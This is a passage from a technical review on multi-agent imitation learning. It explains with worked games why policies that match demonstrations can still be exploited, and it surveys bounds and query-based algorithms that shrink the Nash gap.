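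## Why policies that match the demonstrations can still be exploited

The CoDAIL theorem bounds what one demonstrator could gain by deviating while the other demonstrators behave as before. Anyone who plans to deploy the learned policies is concerned instead with what an opponent could gain against those policies. The learned policies can be far from equilibrium even if the demonstrators are in an exact Nash equilibrium under the true reward, the recordings are unlimited, and the policies reproduce all the recorded behaviour. This is because some of the behaviour that keeps the demonstrators in equilibrium may never appear in the recordings.

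In chess, for example, a master who knows how to refute an opening trap rarely has to, because strong opponents know the trap would fail. Someone who learns only from recordings of the master's games may never see the refutation, and may well fall into the trap.

### Matching returns and limiting deviations

With a single agent, the problem doesn't arise. Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap and the regret gap are then the same number. The most that any policy can earn is a fixed amount V*, whoever is deviating, so

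(V* − V(π)) − (V* − V(π_E)) = V(π_E) − V(π)

With several agents, the best return an agent can get by deviating depends on how the others behave. This return can differ between the learners and the demonstrators, so it no longer cancels when the two groups are compared.

Matching the demonstrators' returns, by contrast, is about as easy with many agents as with one. As long as nobody deviates, we can treat the group as a single agent that picks joint actions, and apply the single-agent theory once for each agent's reward. Tang and colleagues show that in a game of H steps, if a cloned joint policy differs from the demonstrators' by ε on average over the states the demonstrators visit, the value gap is at most of order εH². The bound is quadratic because errors compound, and a mistake at any of the H steps can affect up to H steps. A learner that can practise in the environment sees where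 its mistakes lead, and if it matches the demonstrators to within ε per step, its value gap is at most of order εH. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1, leaving out constants.

To see why these results don't carry over to deviations, Tang and colleagues split the gain from deviating into three parts. In the notation used here, if agent i switches from the learned policy πᵢ to some other policy πᵢ′, its gain Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) is the sum of

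- the effect of facing learners instead of demonstrators, Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π_E,₋ᵢ)
- the gain from the same deviation among demonstrators, Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π_E,₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π_E)
- the shortfall in return when nobody deviates, Vᵢ(π_E) − Vᵢ(π)

If the demonstrators are in equilibrium, no deviation among them gains anything, and good imitation keeps the shortfall small. But neither fact limits how much more a deviation could gain against the learners than against the demonstrators. A deviation may lead to states the demonstrators never visited, where the learners may react quite differently from them. In the navigation example, a driver who ignores the app might cause a jam on a road that was always clear before. The new app has no record of how the old one would have redirected everyone else.

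Most earlier methods aimed only to match behaviour in the recorded states. Viano and colleagues say Tang and colleagues were the first to make a small Nash gap an explicit goal of imitation learning with N players.

### A game with one unseen state

Tang and colleagues prove that facing learners can have about as large an effect as the game allows. Their example has two agents, three actions (a₁, a₂ and a₃) and a shared reward that depends only on the state. In the table, (a₂, a₁) means that agent 1 plays a₂ and agent 2 plays a₁.

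| State | Reward | Demonstrators | Learners | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | 0 | both play a₁ | both play a₁ | s₁ after (a₂, a₁), otherwise s₂ |
| s₁ | 0 | both play a₃ | both play a₁ | s₃ after (a₂, a₁), but s₄ after (a₁, a₁) or if agent 2 plays a₃ |
| s₂, s₄, s₆, … | 0 | any action | same as the demonstrators | the next even-numbered state |
| s₃, s₅, s₇, … | 1 | any action | same as the demonstrators | the next odd-numbered state |

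Both demonstrators play a₁ at the start, so the group moves to s₂ and then along the even-numbered states, earning nothing. The learners do the same, so their occupancy measure equals that of the demonstrators and the value gap is zero under every reward.

Suppose agent 1 deviates by playing a₂ at the start. Agent 2 still plays a₁, so the group moves to s₁. If agent 2 is a demonstrator, it plays a₃ there, and the group moves to s₄ whatever agent 1 does. The deviation gains nothing, so the demonstrators are in equilibrium. If agent 2 is a learner, it plays a₁ in s₁, so agent 1 can take the group to s₃ by playing a₂ again. Agent 1 then earns 1 at each of the remaining H − 2 steps. With H = 100, the Nash gap is 98, the most any behaviour in this game can earn.

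More recordings wouldn't help, because none of them would contain s₁. Choosing at random in unseen states, as one version of behaviour cloning does, wouldn't solve the problem either, because agent 2 would then play a₁ in s₁ a third of the time, and agent 1 could still gain at least 32 on average.

Tang and colleagues state their results for correlated equilibria because their agents receive recommendations. In this example nobody randomises, so the result also holds for Nash equilibria.

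"Exploited" is slightly misleading here because the agents share the reward, so when agent 1 deviates, agent 2 also earns 98 instead of nothing. The demonstrators were stuck in a poor equilibrium, and the learner's ignorance lets the group escape it. The example proves that the learned policies are not in equilibrium, but we need players whose interests conflict to show that a deviation can hurt the learner.

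### Players with opposing interests

Freihaut and colleagues give a zero-sum example. They also note that in Tang and colleagues' game, a learner who knew the rules but not the rewards could protect itself by playing a₃ in s₁. That action always leads back to states in the recordings, so the learner could choose it without having seen a demonstrator do so.

Their own game removes this escape. If either player leaves the demonstrated route, play moves to an unseen state in which each player has one safe action. The opponent can punish any other action, and the punished player then loses 1 per step for the rest of the game. Every pair of actions leads to a different new state, and the learner does not know which of these states are bad because it never sees the rewards. Knowing the rules is therefore no help. (The printed rules make the demonstrators' opening action the same as the safe one,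 which would give the answer away. The proof, however, treats the recordings as uninformative about the safe action.)

A learner that commits to one of three actions in the unseen state has a one in three chance of choosing the safe one. Freihaut and colleagues add up the two players' gains from deviating, average over which action is safe, and get (4/3)/(1 − γ), or about 133 when γ is 0.99. They state a lower bound of 1/(1 − γ) for every learner, but their calculation assumes that the opponent can punish whichever unsafe action the learner takes. An opponent can't reliably do this to a learner that randomises, so that learner may lose less. In their simulations of this game, behaviour cloning failed completely when the demonstrators always took the same route.

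In both of these games, the deviation that exposes the learner would not have lowered the deviating player's payoff against the demonstrators. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can also be exploited through a deviation that would have lowered it, so it isn't enough for the recordings to cover every state that a best response to the demonstrators could lead to. In the paper's game, player 2 decides at the start whether to enter a state where the two play a form of matching pennies that favours player 1. A sensible opponent of the demonstrators stays out, as in the chess example, so the recordings don't show how player 1 should play there.

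A simpler original game illustrates the same point. Once player 2 enters the unseen state, player 1 chooses left or right at every step. One choice wins 0.5 from player 2 and the other loses 1 to player 2, but only the demonstrator knows which. A learner that picks each with equal probability loses 0.25 per step on average, and any other mixture does worse in one of the two possible versions of the game. Over 99 steps, player 2 would lose about 50 by entering against the demonstrator but gain about 25 against the learner. In terms of the three parts above, player 2 gains about 75 from facing a learner instead of the demonstrator, which more than offsets the loss of about 50 from deviating among demonstrators.

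Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, there is a game of the kind they study in which the learned policies have a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60, where H is the number of steps. For 100 steps this bound is 1.65, which is small compared with the possible returns. But it grows linearly with the length of the game, and no amount of extra data removes it.

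### When an exact match is enough

All these failures involve states that the demonstrators never visit. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators visit every state and the match is exact, the learned policies have a Nash gap of zero. This is because an occupancy measure determines a policy's actions in every state the policy visits, so the learned policies are the same as the demonstrators' policies.

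An almost exact match gives much less protection. Suppose we vary Tang and colleagues' game so that the first demonstrator mistakenly plays a₂ at the start of one game in 10,000. The mistake doesn't lower that demonstrator's reward, so the demonstrators are still in equilibrium, and the recordings now cover every state in which the actions matter. To match exactly, the learners would have to play a₃ in s₁. If they play a₁ there instead, they differ from the demonstrators at one step of one game in 10,000. When H is 100 and each occupancy measure is scaled to add up to one, the total difference between the two measures is two parts in a million. But an agent that deviates reaches s₁ in every game, so the Nash gap is still 98.

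The learner must match the demonstrators' actions as well as the states they visit. Some imitation methods compare only how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state, which is convenient if the recordings don't include actions. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with three states, two actions and a shared reward in which policies that match the state visits earn far less than the demonstrators. Play is equally likely to start in any of the three states, so every policy visits all of them. The demonstrators both always play a₁, spend a third of their time in each state and earn 2/3 per step on average. In the learned policies, agent 1 plays a₁ and agent 2 plays a₂. The agents also spend a third of their time in each state, but they earn −1 at every step because they choose different actions.

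If agent 2 switches to a₁, the group behaves like the demonstrators again. Agent 2's average reward then rises from −1 to 2/3, so the Nash gap is at least

(5/3)/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 this is about 167, out of a possible 200. This failure differs from the earlier ones because the value gap is just as large. The learned policies do badly even if nobody deviates, so comparing returns would reveal the problem. The failure happens because the reward depends on the actions, and different actions can produce the same pattern of visits. It can also happen with a single agent.

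If the match covers both states and actions but the demonstrators leave some states unvisited, the Nash gap can again be of order 1/(1 − γ). Bergerault and colleagues prove this by extending Tang and colleagues' game to play that never ends. (Their version gives s₁ a reward of 1, so even a demonstrator could gain γ by deviating into s₁ once. With a reward of 0 there, as in the original, the demonstrators are in exact equilibrium and the learners' Nash gap is γ²/(1 − γ), or 98 for γ = 0.99.)

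Bergerault and colleagues call a bound on the Nash gap consistent if it falls to zero along with the imitation error. The example rules out a consistent bound for Markov games in general, because its Nash gap is positive even though its imitation error is zero. The value gap always has a consistent bound, ε_ρ/(1 − γ), where ε_ρ is the total difference between the two occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to one.

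### Why the matching error is a poor guide to the Nash gap

Even when the Nash gap shrinks with the error, policies with the same error can have different Nash gaps. At the one-lane bridge, suppose the demonstrators always let A go first. If A always goes and B mistakenly goes too in 5% of meetings, ε_ρ is 0.1 and the Nash gap is 0.15. If instead each driver independently makes the wrong choice in about 2.5% of meetings, ε_ρ is still 0.1, but the Nash gap is 0.072.

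Bergerault and colleagues define the smallest possible Nash gap for a given error ε_ρ as the minimum over all equilibria of a game and all policies whose occupancy measure is exactly ε_ρ away from that of the chosen equilibrium. In the bridge example, the minimum for ε_ρ = 0.1 is the 0.072 just mentioned. It is easy to find because there are only two drivers with two actions each.

They prove that computing this minimum is PPAD-hard in general, even for two players in a one-step game with fully known payoffs. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because each one amounts to finding another end of a path in an enormous network, given one end. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in this class, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm solves these hardest problems.

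The proof shows that a fast method for computing the minimum would also let us find an approximate equilibrium quickly. We would take the players' actions one at a time, replace the payoffs of an action with a value lower than any in the original game, and compute the minimum again. If the minimum rises, the equilibrium we are looking for requires that action, and otherwise we can leave it out. This leaves a list of the actions that some approximate equilibrium uses. A player in equilibrium must be nearly indifferent between the actions it uses, so we can then quickly compute their probabilities by solving a set of linear conditions.

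This hardness result applies only to finding the best possible guarantee from the matching error alone. If we know the game and have a particular set of learned policies, we can find their Nash gap by solving one single-agent problem for each agent, which is easy when the number of states is modest. Bergerault and colleagues also point out that their result does not rule out formulas for this guarantee that are hard to evaluate. They derive upper bounds under extra assumptions about the game.

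The result matters mostly because researchers can measure the matching error in practice, but they can't directly compute the Nash gap of the learned policies without the true reward, however simple the game is.

### Deviations under a recovered reward

A recovered reward may seem to fill this gap, since we can compute returns under it. Let V̂ᵢ be agent i's return under its recovered reward. The CoDAIL theorem limits

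V̂ᵢ(πᵢ′, π_E,₋ᵢ) − V̂ᵢ(π_E)

but to deploy the learned policies among strategic opponents, we need a limit on

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

The two expressions use different rewards and different policies, and either difference alone can make the guarantee useless. In Tang and colleagues' game, the Nash gap under the true reward is 0 for the demonstrators and 98 for the learners. In the bridge example, drivers who each go nine times in ten are fairly close to equilibrium under the log-policy reward but far from it under the true one.

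Extending the theorem to the learned policies would not be enough either, if it still used the recovered reward. Suppose that in Tang and colleagues' game, each agent receives a recovered reward of 1 for taking the recorded action in a recorded state and 0 for anything else. The demonstrators and the learners are then both in exact equilibrium under this reward. But agent 1 could still gain 98 under the true reward by deviating from the learned policies, because only the recovered reward gives it an incentive to stay on the recorded route.

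A guarantee that held under every possible reward would be much stronger. Tang and colleagues prove that if the learners' regret is no larger than the demonstrators' under every reward, and agents can deviate in any way, the two groups must behave identically in every state the demonstrators visit. A simple reward shows why: every agent receives −1 whenever the group takes a particular joint action in a particular state. Any agent can avoid the penalty by changing its own action there, so the group's regret equals how often it incurs the penalty. The learners must therefore take each joint action in each state no more often than the demonstrators do. Since the frequencies have the same total for both groups, they must all be equal.

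Under the true reward alone, equal regret doesn't imply similar behaviour, since both conventions at the bridge have a regret of zero.

If the demonstrators are in equilibrium under the true reward, a guarantee that covers every reward would ensure that the learned policies are too. Recordings alone can't provide such a guarantee in general. In Tang and colleagues' game, learners that play a₁ in s₁ and learners that play a₃ there both match the recordings perfectly, but only those that play a₃ would satisfy the guarantee.

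## Assumptions and extra data that make stronger guarantees possible

A game that lasts one step has no unseen states, so recordings of it can support a guarantee that covers many rewards at once. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) gave such a guarantee nine years before CoDAIL. The CoDAIL theorem concerns only some reward, whereas *Computational Rationalization* requires that, under every reward in a class, the learned behaviour has no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour. If the class contains the true reward and the demonstrators are in an ε-equilibrium under it, then the learners are also in an ε-equilibrium under it, without anyone having to identify the true reward.

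### Regret under every reward in a class

The method assumes that we know which features of an outcome might matter to the players. For drivers choosing a route, these might be travel time, distance and fuel. A reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w. The joint behaviour σ is a probability distribution over joint actions and may be correlated. A deviation f is a rule such as "take route 2 whenever the recommendation is route 1", and r_f(σ) lists the average changes in the deviating player's features if that player adopts the rule. The gain from f is the weighted sum of these changes, and the regret is the largest gain over all players and deviations. The condition on the predicted behaviour σ̂ is

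Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ_E | w), for every w

where σ_E is the demonstrated behaviour. These are infinitely many conditions, but Waugh and colleagues prove that a finite set of linear constraints is equivalent to them. For every deviation f, there must be non-negative numbers q_f(g) that add up to one and satisfy

r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g q_f(g) r_g(σ_E)

where the sum runs over all deviations g. In other words, the feature changes from any deviation under the prediction must be a weighted average of the changes from deviations under the recorded behaviour. An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, so the regret cannot be higher for any w. Conversely, if some deviation's changes fell outside all these averages, there would be weights w under which the prediction had more regret. Behaviour that meets the constraints is called an inverse correlated equilibrium.

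Many predictions usually meet them, and Waugh and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy. Among the permitted predictions, it has the lowest worst-case log loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened. It has the form

σ̂(a) ∝ exp( −Σ_f θ_f · r_f(a) )

Here r_f(a) is the change in features if a player applies the deviation f to the joint action a, and θ_f is a set of fitted weights. Each deviation has its own set of weights, so the method does not identify a single reward.

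How well the prediction matches the demonstrated behaviour depends heavily on the features, as an example made up for this report shows. Suppose two drivers always keep right, and the only feature is whether they match sides. Switching from right to left changes this feature by −1, and no other deviation changes it. Any prediction under which deviations change the match rate by between −1 and 0 is therefore allowed. This includes both drivers picking sides by independent fair coin tosses, since switching sides would then not affect how often they match. This prediction has the highest entropy, so it is the one chosen. It is an equilibrium, as guaranteed, but the drivers match only half the time instead of always.

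An extended version of the paper, *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018), allows a further constraint that keeps each player's average features the same as in the recordings. The predicted drivers then always match, but they both keep left half the time. If we instead add a feature for keeping right, the original constraints are enough to reproduce the recordings exactly. At the extreme, a separate feature for every joint action would allow any shared reward. The prediction would then have to copy the recordings exactly, by the argument of Tang and colleagues about regret under every reward. A larger class of rewards is more likely to contain the true one, but the prediction can then fill in less of what a small sample misses.

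With few features, the method needs little data. To estimate every feature change to within a fraction η of the largest possible change, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

log(2|Φ|K/δ) / (2η²)

recordings, where |Φ| is the number of deviations and K the number of features. Take seven drivers with four routes each and four features. There are 84 ways for a driver to replace one route with another, so about 475 recordings are enough for η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, although the game has 16,384 joint actions.

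### Tests of inverse correlated equilibrium

Waugh and colleagues simulated a game of this size, with drivers who cared mainly about travel time and a little about fuel. Their inverse equilibrium method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each joint action occurred did better only after about 10,000 observations. The inverse equilibrium method could not match the drivers exactly, because they were in an equilibrium chosen for its high total reward and the constraints do not require high total reward.

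They then changed the game and predicted the new behaviour from recordings of the old. The comparison is with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that used the same features but ignored the drivers' incentives to deviate:

| Change to the game | Log loss, logistic regression | Log loss, inverse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
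| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The true behaviour has a loss of about 2.7, so inverse equilibrium removed between 40% and 75% of the avoidable loss that remained with logistic regression. (Waugh and colleagues give 6.8 as the loss of a uniform guess, but 16,384 equally likely outcomes would give 14. The scale of the numbers is therefore unclear, though the ranking is not.)

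They also used recorded decisions from a laboratory game in which four students repeatedly chose whether to enter a market whose payoff fell with the number of entrants. The organisers set the payoffs so that players in a Nash equilibrium would enter half the time on average. If the students had played this way, a uniform guess over the 16 outcomes would have been about as good as any fixed prediction. Frequency counts did slightly better than the uniform guess, and inverse equilibrium did better than both frequency counts and logistic regression at every sample size. When the researchers added features that summarised earlier rounds, logistic regression was best for small samples and inverse equilibrium was best for large ones.

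The last test used data on six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties, with 2,205 observations over 15 years. In each quarter, a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing. Compared with simple frequencies, logistic regression lowered the log loss by 2.6%, a single-agent inverse method by 4.3% and inverse equilibrium by 6.3%. All three were about equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so inverse equilibrium's advantage came from predicting which chain would act.

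These improvements in prediction are fairly small. We don't know the chains' true rewards, so the test cannot show whether the chains or the predictions were near equilibrium. It does suggest that incentives to deviate contain useful information about behaviour.

The guarantee covers the predicted joint behaviour under every reward in the class. It generally ensures a correlated equilibrium, so the players may need a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to carry out the prediction. In two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, if the demonstrators are in an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player can follow its own part of the prediction independently, and the result is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

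The main drawback is that we must know the features of outcomes nobody chose. A traffic model can supply these for a route. In a long game, they also depend on how the other agents would react to a deviation, which recordings may not show.

### Games with dominant strategies

An assumption about the game can make these reactions unimportant. A policy is dominant if it is a best response to whatever the other agents do. In a second-price auction, for instance, bidding one's true value is dominant. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if every demonstrator's policy is dominant under the true reward, the learned policies satisfy

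NashGap(π) ≤ 2nε_BC / (1 − γ)²

where n is the number of agents. The cloning error ε_BC compares each agent's learned and demonstrated action probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all actions. It averages this total over the states the demonstrators visit and takes the value for the worst agent, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The proof works because no agent can do better against the learners than by playing its demonstrated policy π_E,i. The Nash gap is therefore the largest value of

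Vᵢ(π_E,i, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

Both returns are close to Vᵢ(π_E) if the cloning error is small, because both joint policies act much like the demonstrators in the states the demonstrators visit. A deviation may still reach an unseen state, but it cannot earn more than π_E,i does.

With two agents and γ = 0.9, the bound is 400ε_BC, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 requires a cloning error of at most 0.00125. If each agent has two actions, the learned probability of an action may then be wrong by only 0.000625 on average. (The proof gives a factor of 2n − 1 instead of 2n, which raises the permitted cloning error to 0.00167.) With γ = 0.99, the error would have to be 100 times smaller. Bergerault and colleagues think an error of about 0.01 is achievable with tens of thousands of examples in a small game. At γ = 0.9, that error gives a bound of 4, while the gap for any policies is at most 20.

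This guarantee applies to the learned policies under the true reward and requires only recordings. But we can't check the assumption without knowing the true reward. The assumption also excludes most games in which agents have to coordinate, such as the one-lane bridge, where neither driver has a dominant strategy.

### Limiting how much best responses change

Bergerault and colleagues relax dominance by allowing an agent's best response to change a little when the others' policies change. Suppose the others' policies move by at most ε, averaged over the states the demonstrators visit. The game is δ-continuous if each agent's best responses then move by at most δ(ε), measured in the same way. The bound becomes

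NashGap(π) ≤ (2nε_BC + δ(ε_BC)) / (1 − γ)²

Dominance is the case where δ is always zero. With more than two agents, the definition uses the distance between the other agents' joint policies, so the argument of δ should be (n − 1)ε_BC. When γ = 0.9, a guaranteed gap of 0.5 requires δ(ε_BC) to be below 0.005, so best responses can hardly change.

The bridge game, again an original example, shows when this is realistic. If A goes and B waits, going remains A's best response until B goes more than half the time, and waiting remains B's best response until A goes less than half the time. So δ is zero for cloning errors below 1, even though neither strategy is dominant. If both drivers toss coins, any change in one driver's probability of going makes either going or waiting strictly better for the other, whose best response moves from 50% to 0% or 100%, a distance of 1.

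Such a jump can occur even when the Nash gap is small. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both players show each side half the time. If one shows heads 50.5% of the time, the other's best response also jumps by 1, but the gain from exploiting the error is only 0.01. The continuity condition fails badly here even though the learned policies are nearly in equilibrium. The condition is sufficient for a small Nash gap when δ is small, but it is far from necessary.

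An entropy bonus smooths these jumps. In matching pennies, if the others' policy moves by a small amount ε, the best response with the bonus moves by about ε/λ. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it moves by about 0.1, instead of 1 without the bonus. But an opponent who cares only about the reward has no reason to respond so gradually, so a smaller δ in the game with the bonus does not by itself protect the learner.

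Bergerault and colleagues tested the effect on a two-player game of tag, on a 2 × 3 grid with γ = 0.8, in which the players swap roles after each catch. They computed the equilibrium with an entropy bonus, added random errors to produce imperfect copies, and measured how far the best responses moved. In 400 trials with λ = 0.1, δ and the Nash gap both tended to rise with the cloning error, and the gap stayed below the bound. In a second test with 250 copies for each setting, a larger λ tended to reduce δ. They caution that reducing δ need not reduce the Nash gap in a given game, because the bound is not tight.

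### Correcting for states that deviations reach

If best responses lead to states far from the recorded route, the learner needs to know what the demonstrators would do in those states. Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms for this. MALICE uses the existing recordings and assumes that the demonstrators spend at least a fraction β of their time in every state. BLADES drops this assumption but must be able to ask the demonstrators what they would do in any state.

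Both start from the observation that ordinary cloning weights mistakes by how often the demonstrators visit a state, whereas a deviating agent can visit it much more often. MALICE corrects this by multiplying the cloning error in each state by

(visits when one agent deviates from the learned policies) / (visits by the demonstrators)

It does this for every possible deviation by every agent and minimises the largest of the resulting errors. In the variant of Tang and colleagues' game where play reaches the critical state once in 10,000 games, a mistake in that state gets a weight of 10,000 for the deviation that always reaches it. The learner doesn't need new demonstrations, but it must interact with the environment to find out where deviations lead.

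BLADES generates play under each deviation, queries the demonstrators for their actions in the states reached, and trains on those actions. It extends DAgger, a single-agent method in which an expert labels the states the learner visits.

The guarantees also depend on how serious one mistake can be. Let u be the most that a single joint action can change an agent's return if the demonstrators' policies govern the rest of the game, apart from one agent's deviations. If a car crash ends all hope of reward, u can be nearly as large as the whole return. Tang and colleagues prove these bounds on the regret gap for games of H steps, leaving out constants:

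| Method | Bound on the regret gap | With H = 100, u = 2, ε = 0.001 and β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the joint policy | εuH/β | 200 |
| MALICE | εuH | 0.2 |
| BLADES | εuH | 0.2 |

With rewards between −1 and 1, no agent can gain more than 200 in 100 steps, so the bound for cloning is useless in this example. Adversarial imitation has the same bound as cloning, so interacting with the environment is not enough to remove the factor 1/β.

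The comparison makes MALICE look better than it is, because ε has a different meaning in each row. For cloning it is the ordinary error, and for MALICE it is the largest reweighted error, which can be up to about 1/β times as large for the same policy. MALICE directs the learner's effort to the states that matter, but it can't add information about a state that appears once in 10,000 recordings. Freihaut and colleagues note that the analysis does not give the number of recordings needed to make ε small.

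Tang and colleagues also point out that checking every deviation takes exponential time. With 10 states and five actions, an agent could deviate to any of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, deterministic policies. They leave practical versions to future work. Their guarantees concern the learned recommendations and the true reward. If the demonstrators are in a δ-approximate correlated equilibrium, a regret gap of ε puts the learners in a (δ + ε)-approximate one.

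### The cost of coverage and of queries

For two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues replaced the requirement that demonstrators visit every state with a weaker one, based on a coverage coefficient C. To define C, they consider play in which one player best-responds to the other's learned policy, while the other follows the demonstrator's policy. For each state, they divide how often this play reaches it by how often the demonstrators reach it. C is the largest ratio for one player plus the largest for the other. States that no best response leads to don't affect C, but C is infinite if a best response leads to a state the demonstrators never reach.

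With probability at least 1 − δ, policies cloned from N recorded games have a Nash gap of at most

C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √( |S||A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N )

where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the larger number of actions. The bound concerns the true reward and needs no queries, but C depends on best responses to the learned policies, which we can't compute without that reward. Replacing C with its largest value over all policies the learner might have ended up with gives C_max. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues prove that every method that uses only recordings needs at least of order C_max/ε² of them in some games. Behaviour cloning therefore has the best possible dependence on ε, and when C_max is infinite, collecting more recordings does not help.

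Querying the demonstrator avoids this limit. MAIL-BRO, the first of Freihaut and colleagues' algorithms, repeatedly obtains a best response to the current learned policy, plays that response against the policy, and asks the demonstrator what to do in a state that comes up. An outside procedure must supply the best responses, and it would normally need access to the reward.

MURMAIL replaces the best response with an opponent trained to find the learner's mistakes. In each state, this opponent's reward is the squared difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's action probabilities. The learner cannot observe the difference directly, but two queries in the same state give an unbiased estimate. If the demonstrator answers A the first time and A′ the second, and μ is the learner's policy, the estimate is

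1[A = A′] − 2μ(A) + Σₐ μ(a)²

where the first term is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. The learner then plays against this opponent, asks for the demonstrator's action in a state they reach and shifts its policy towards the answer. If even this opponent can't find large differences, no other opponent can exploit them.

MAIL-WARM, from Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, separates exploration from imitation. For every state and time step, it first trains one player to reach that state while the other follows the demonstrator's policy. It then uses the resulting policies to collect the demonstrator's actions throughout the reachable part of the game and clones them. This brings the cost down a great deal, as a small example with 10 states, five actions, H = 10 (or γ = 0.9), C_max = 2 and ε = 0.5 shows:

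| Method | Order of data sufficient | In the example | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, recordings only | H⁴\|S\|\|A\|C_max²/ε² | 8 million | ×4 |
| MAIL-BRO | H⁴\|S\|\|A\|²/ε⁴ | 40 million | ×16 |
| MURMAIL | H¹²\|S\|⁴\|A\|⁵/ε⁸ | 8 × 10²¹ | ×256 |
| MAIL-WARM | H⁷\|S\|³\|A\|³/ε² | 5 × 10¹² | ×4 |

The example leaves out constants and logarithms, which are not small. With them included and δ = 0.05, the formula for cloning gives about 18 billion recordings. All four are upper bounds, and the algorithms may need far less. In Freihaut and colleagues' simulations, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap in the game where cloning failed completely. When the demonstrators sometimes took one equilibrium route and sometimes the other, C was finite and cloning could be more efficient.

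MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM never use the reward, so their guarantee for the learned policies holds under any zero-sum reward between −1 and 1 for which the demonstrators are in equilibrium. The guarantee covers the true reward only if the demonstrators were in equilibrium under it, and queries can't show that they were.

They also require demonstrators who are still available and who answer as they would act. A chess program meets both requirements in any position, but the drivers in an old traffic recording can no longer be asked, and a driver asked about an unfamiliar emergency may not know what they would do.

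### Generalising from similar states

The bounds above treat states as unrelated, although a driver usually knows how to cross a junction they have never seen. Viano and colleagues study linear Markov games, which make this kind of generalisation precise by describing each state and action with d known features. When the other players follow the demonstrators' policies, an agent's expected reward and next-state probabilities must both be linear in these features.

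Cloning then depends on whether the recordings cover the features that best responses lead to, rather than the states themselves. An unseen state does no harm if its features are a combination of features that occur often in the recordings. If a feature appears only after a deviation, the recordings still give the learner no information about its effect. Viano and colleagues use this idea to define a feature coverage coefficient, C_φ, which is never larger than C_max and can be finite when C_max is infinite.

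Choosing the features is difficult because they have to distinguish situations that really differ while treating similar ones alike. If every state and action had the same features, C_φ would be 1, the lowest possible value, but the linearity assumption would hold only if the next state did not depend on the current state or action.

Ignoring logarithms, cloning needs of order

H⁵ C_φ² d B² / ε²

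recorded games, where B limits the size of the unknown coefficients in the linear functions. With queries, Viano and colleagues' algorithm needs H⁷d⁴B⁴/ε² of them and has no coverage requirement. Neither expression includes the number of states. The algorithm rewards a player for reaching unfamiliar combinations of features while the opponent follows the demonstrator's policy, and then clones the opponent's recorded actions.

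In a race between two players to a goal on a 3 × 3 grid with 72 states, cloning with 288 features, one for each state and action, fitted the recordings perfectly but left a large Nash gap. Cloning also failed with 80 features that described how states relate to one another. With 262 features from a linear neural network, the gap fell to zero, so a small number of features is neither necessary nor sufficient for good coverage. The query algorithm succeeded with both sets that had failed for cloning. It was faster with the set of 80, for which d⁴ is 168 times smaller than for the set of 288.

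For larger games, Viano and colleagues replaced the fixed features with those learned by a neural network, at which point the theorem no longer applies. A perfect solver answered the queries. In noughts and crosses, the query method eliminated most of the Nash gap and cloning did not. The exact gap is too hard to compute in Connect Four, so they measured how often the learned first player won:

| Opponent | With queries | Cloning |
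|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver with the least noise | 32% | 0% |
| Solver with moderate noise | 81% | 21% |
| Solver with the most noise | 97% | 54% |

Queries helped against every opponent. But the first player can force a win in Connect Four, so a player who wins only 21% of games against an approximate best response is still far from equilibrium.

### Very large populations

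Mean-field games avoid the problem of unseen states in another way, by modelling populations so large that one agent's behaviour does not change the distribution of agents across states. If one driver in a city deviates, for example, the others don't end up in unfamiliar situations. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) studies how much one agent could gain by deviating when everyone else has adopted the learned policy.

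The answer depends on how the population affects an individual. If it affects only the reward, for example by making crowded places unpleasant, the gap for a cloned policy is at most of order

H²(r_max + 2L_r)ε_BC

where r_max is the largest reward and L_r measures how strongly the reward responds to the population. This has the same dependence on H as cloning a single agent. The guarantee covers the learned policy under the true reward, needs no queries and has no coverage coefficient. The demonstrators must be in a Nash equilibrium, and the reward must change smoothly with the population.

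If the population also affects how agents move, as in a traffic jam, small errors can compound. A slightly wrong policy changes the traffic, so agents end up in different places at the next step and make further errors there. Ramponi and colleagues obtain upper bounds that grow exponentially with H in this case. If each step increased a discrepancy by 10%, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Upper bounds like these suggest but do not prove that imitation is this hard.

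Several earlier mean-field methods hold the population at the demonstrators' distribution while training a single learner, much as the CoDAIL proof holds the other agents at their demonstrated policies. A learner that matches the demonstrators under that condition may stop matching them once the whole population uses its policy. Ramponi and colleagues therefore propose accounting for the policy's effect on the population during training. They prove a bound on the error, measured with that effect included, that grows only with H², but they leave a practical algorithm to later work.

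## Simulation experiments on how closely behaviour is reproduced

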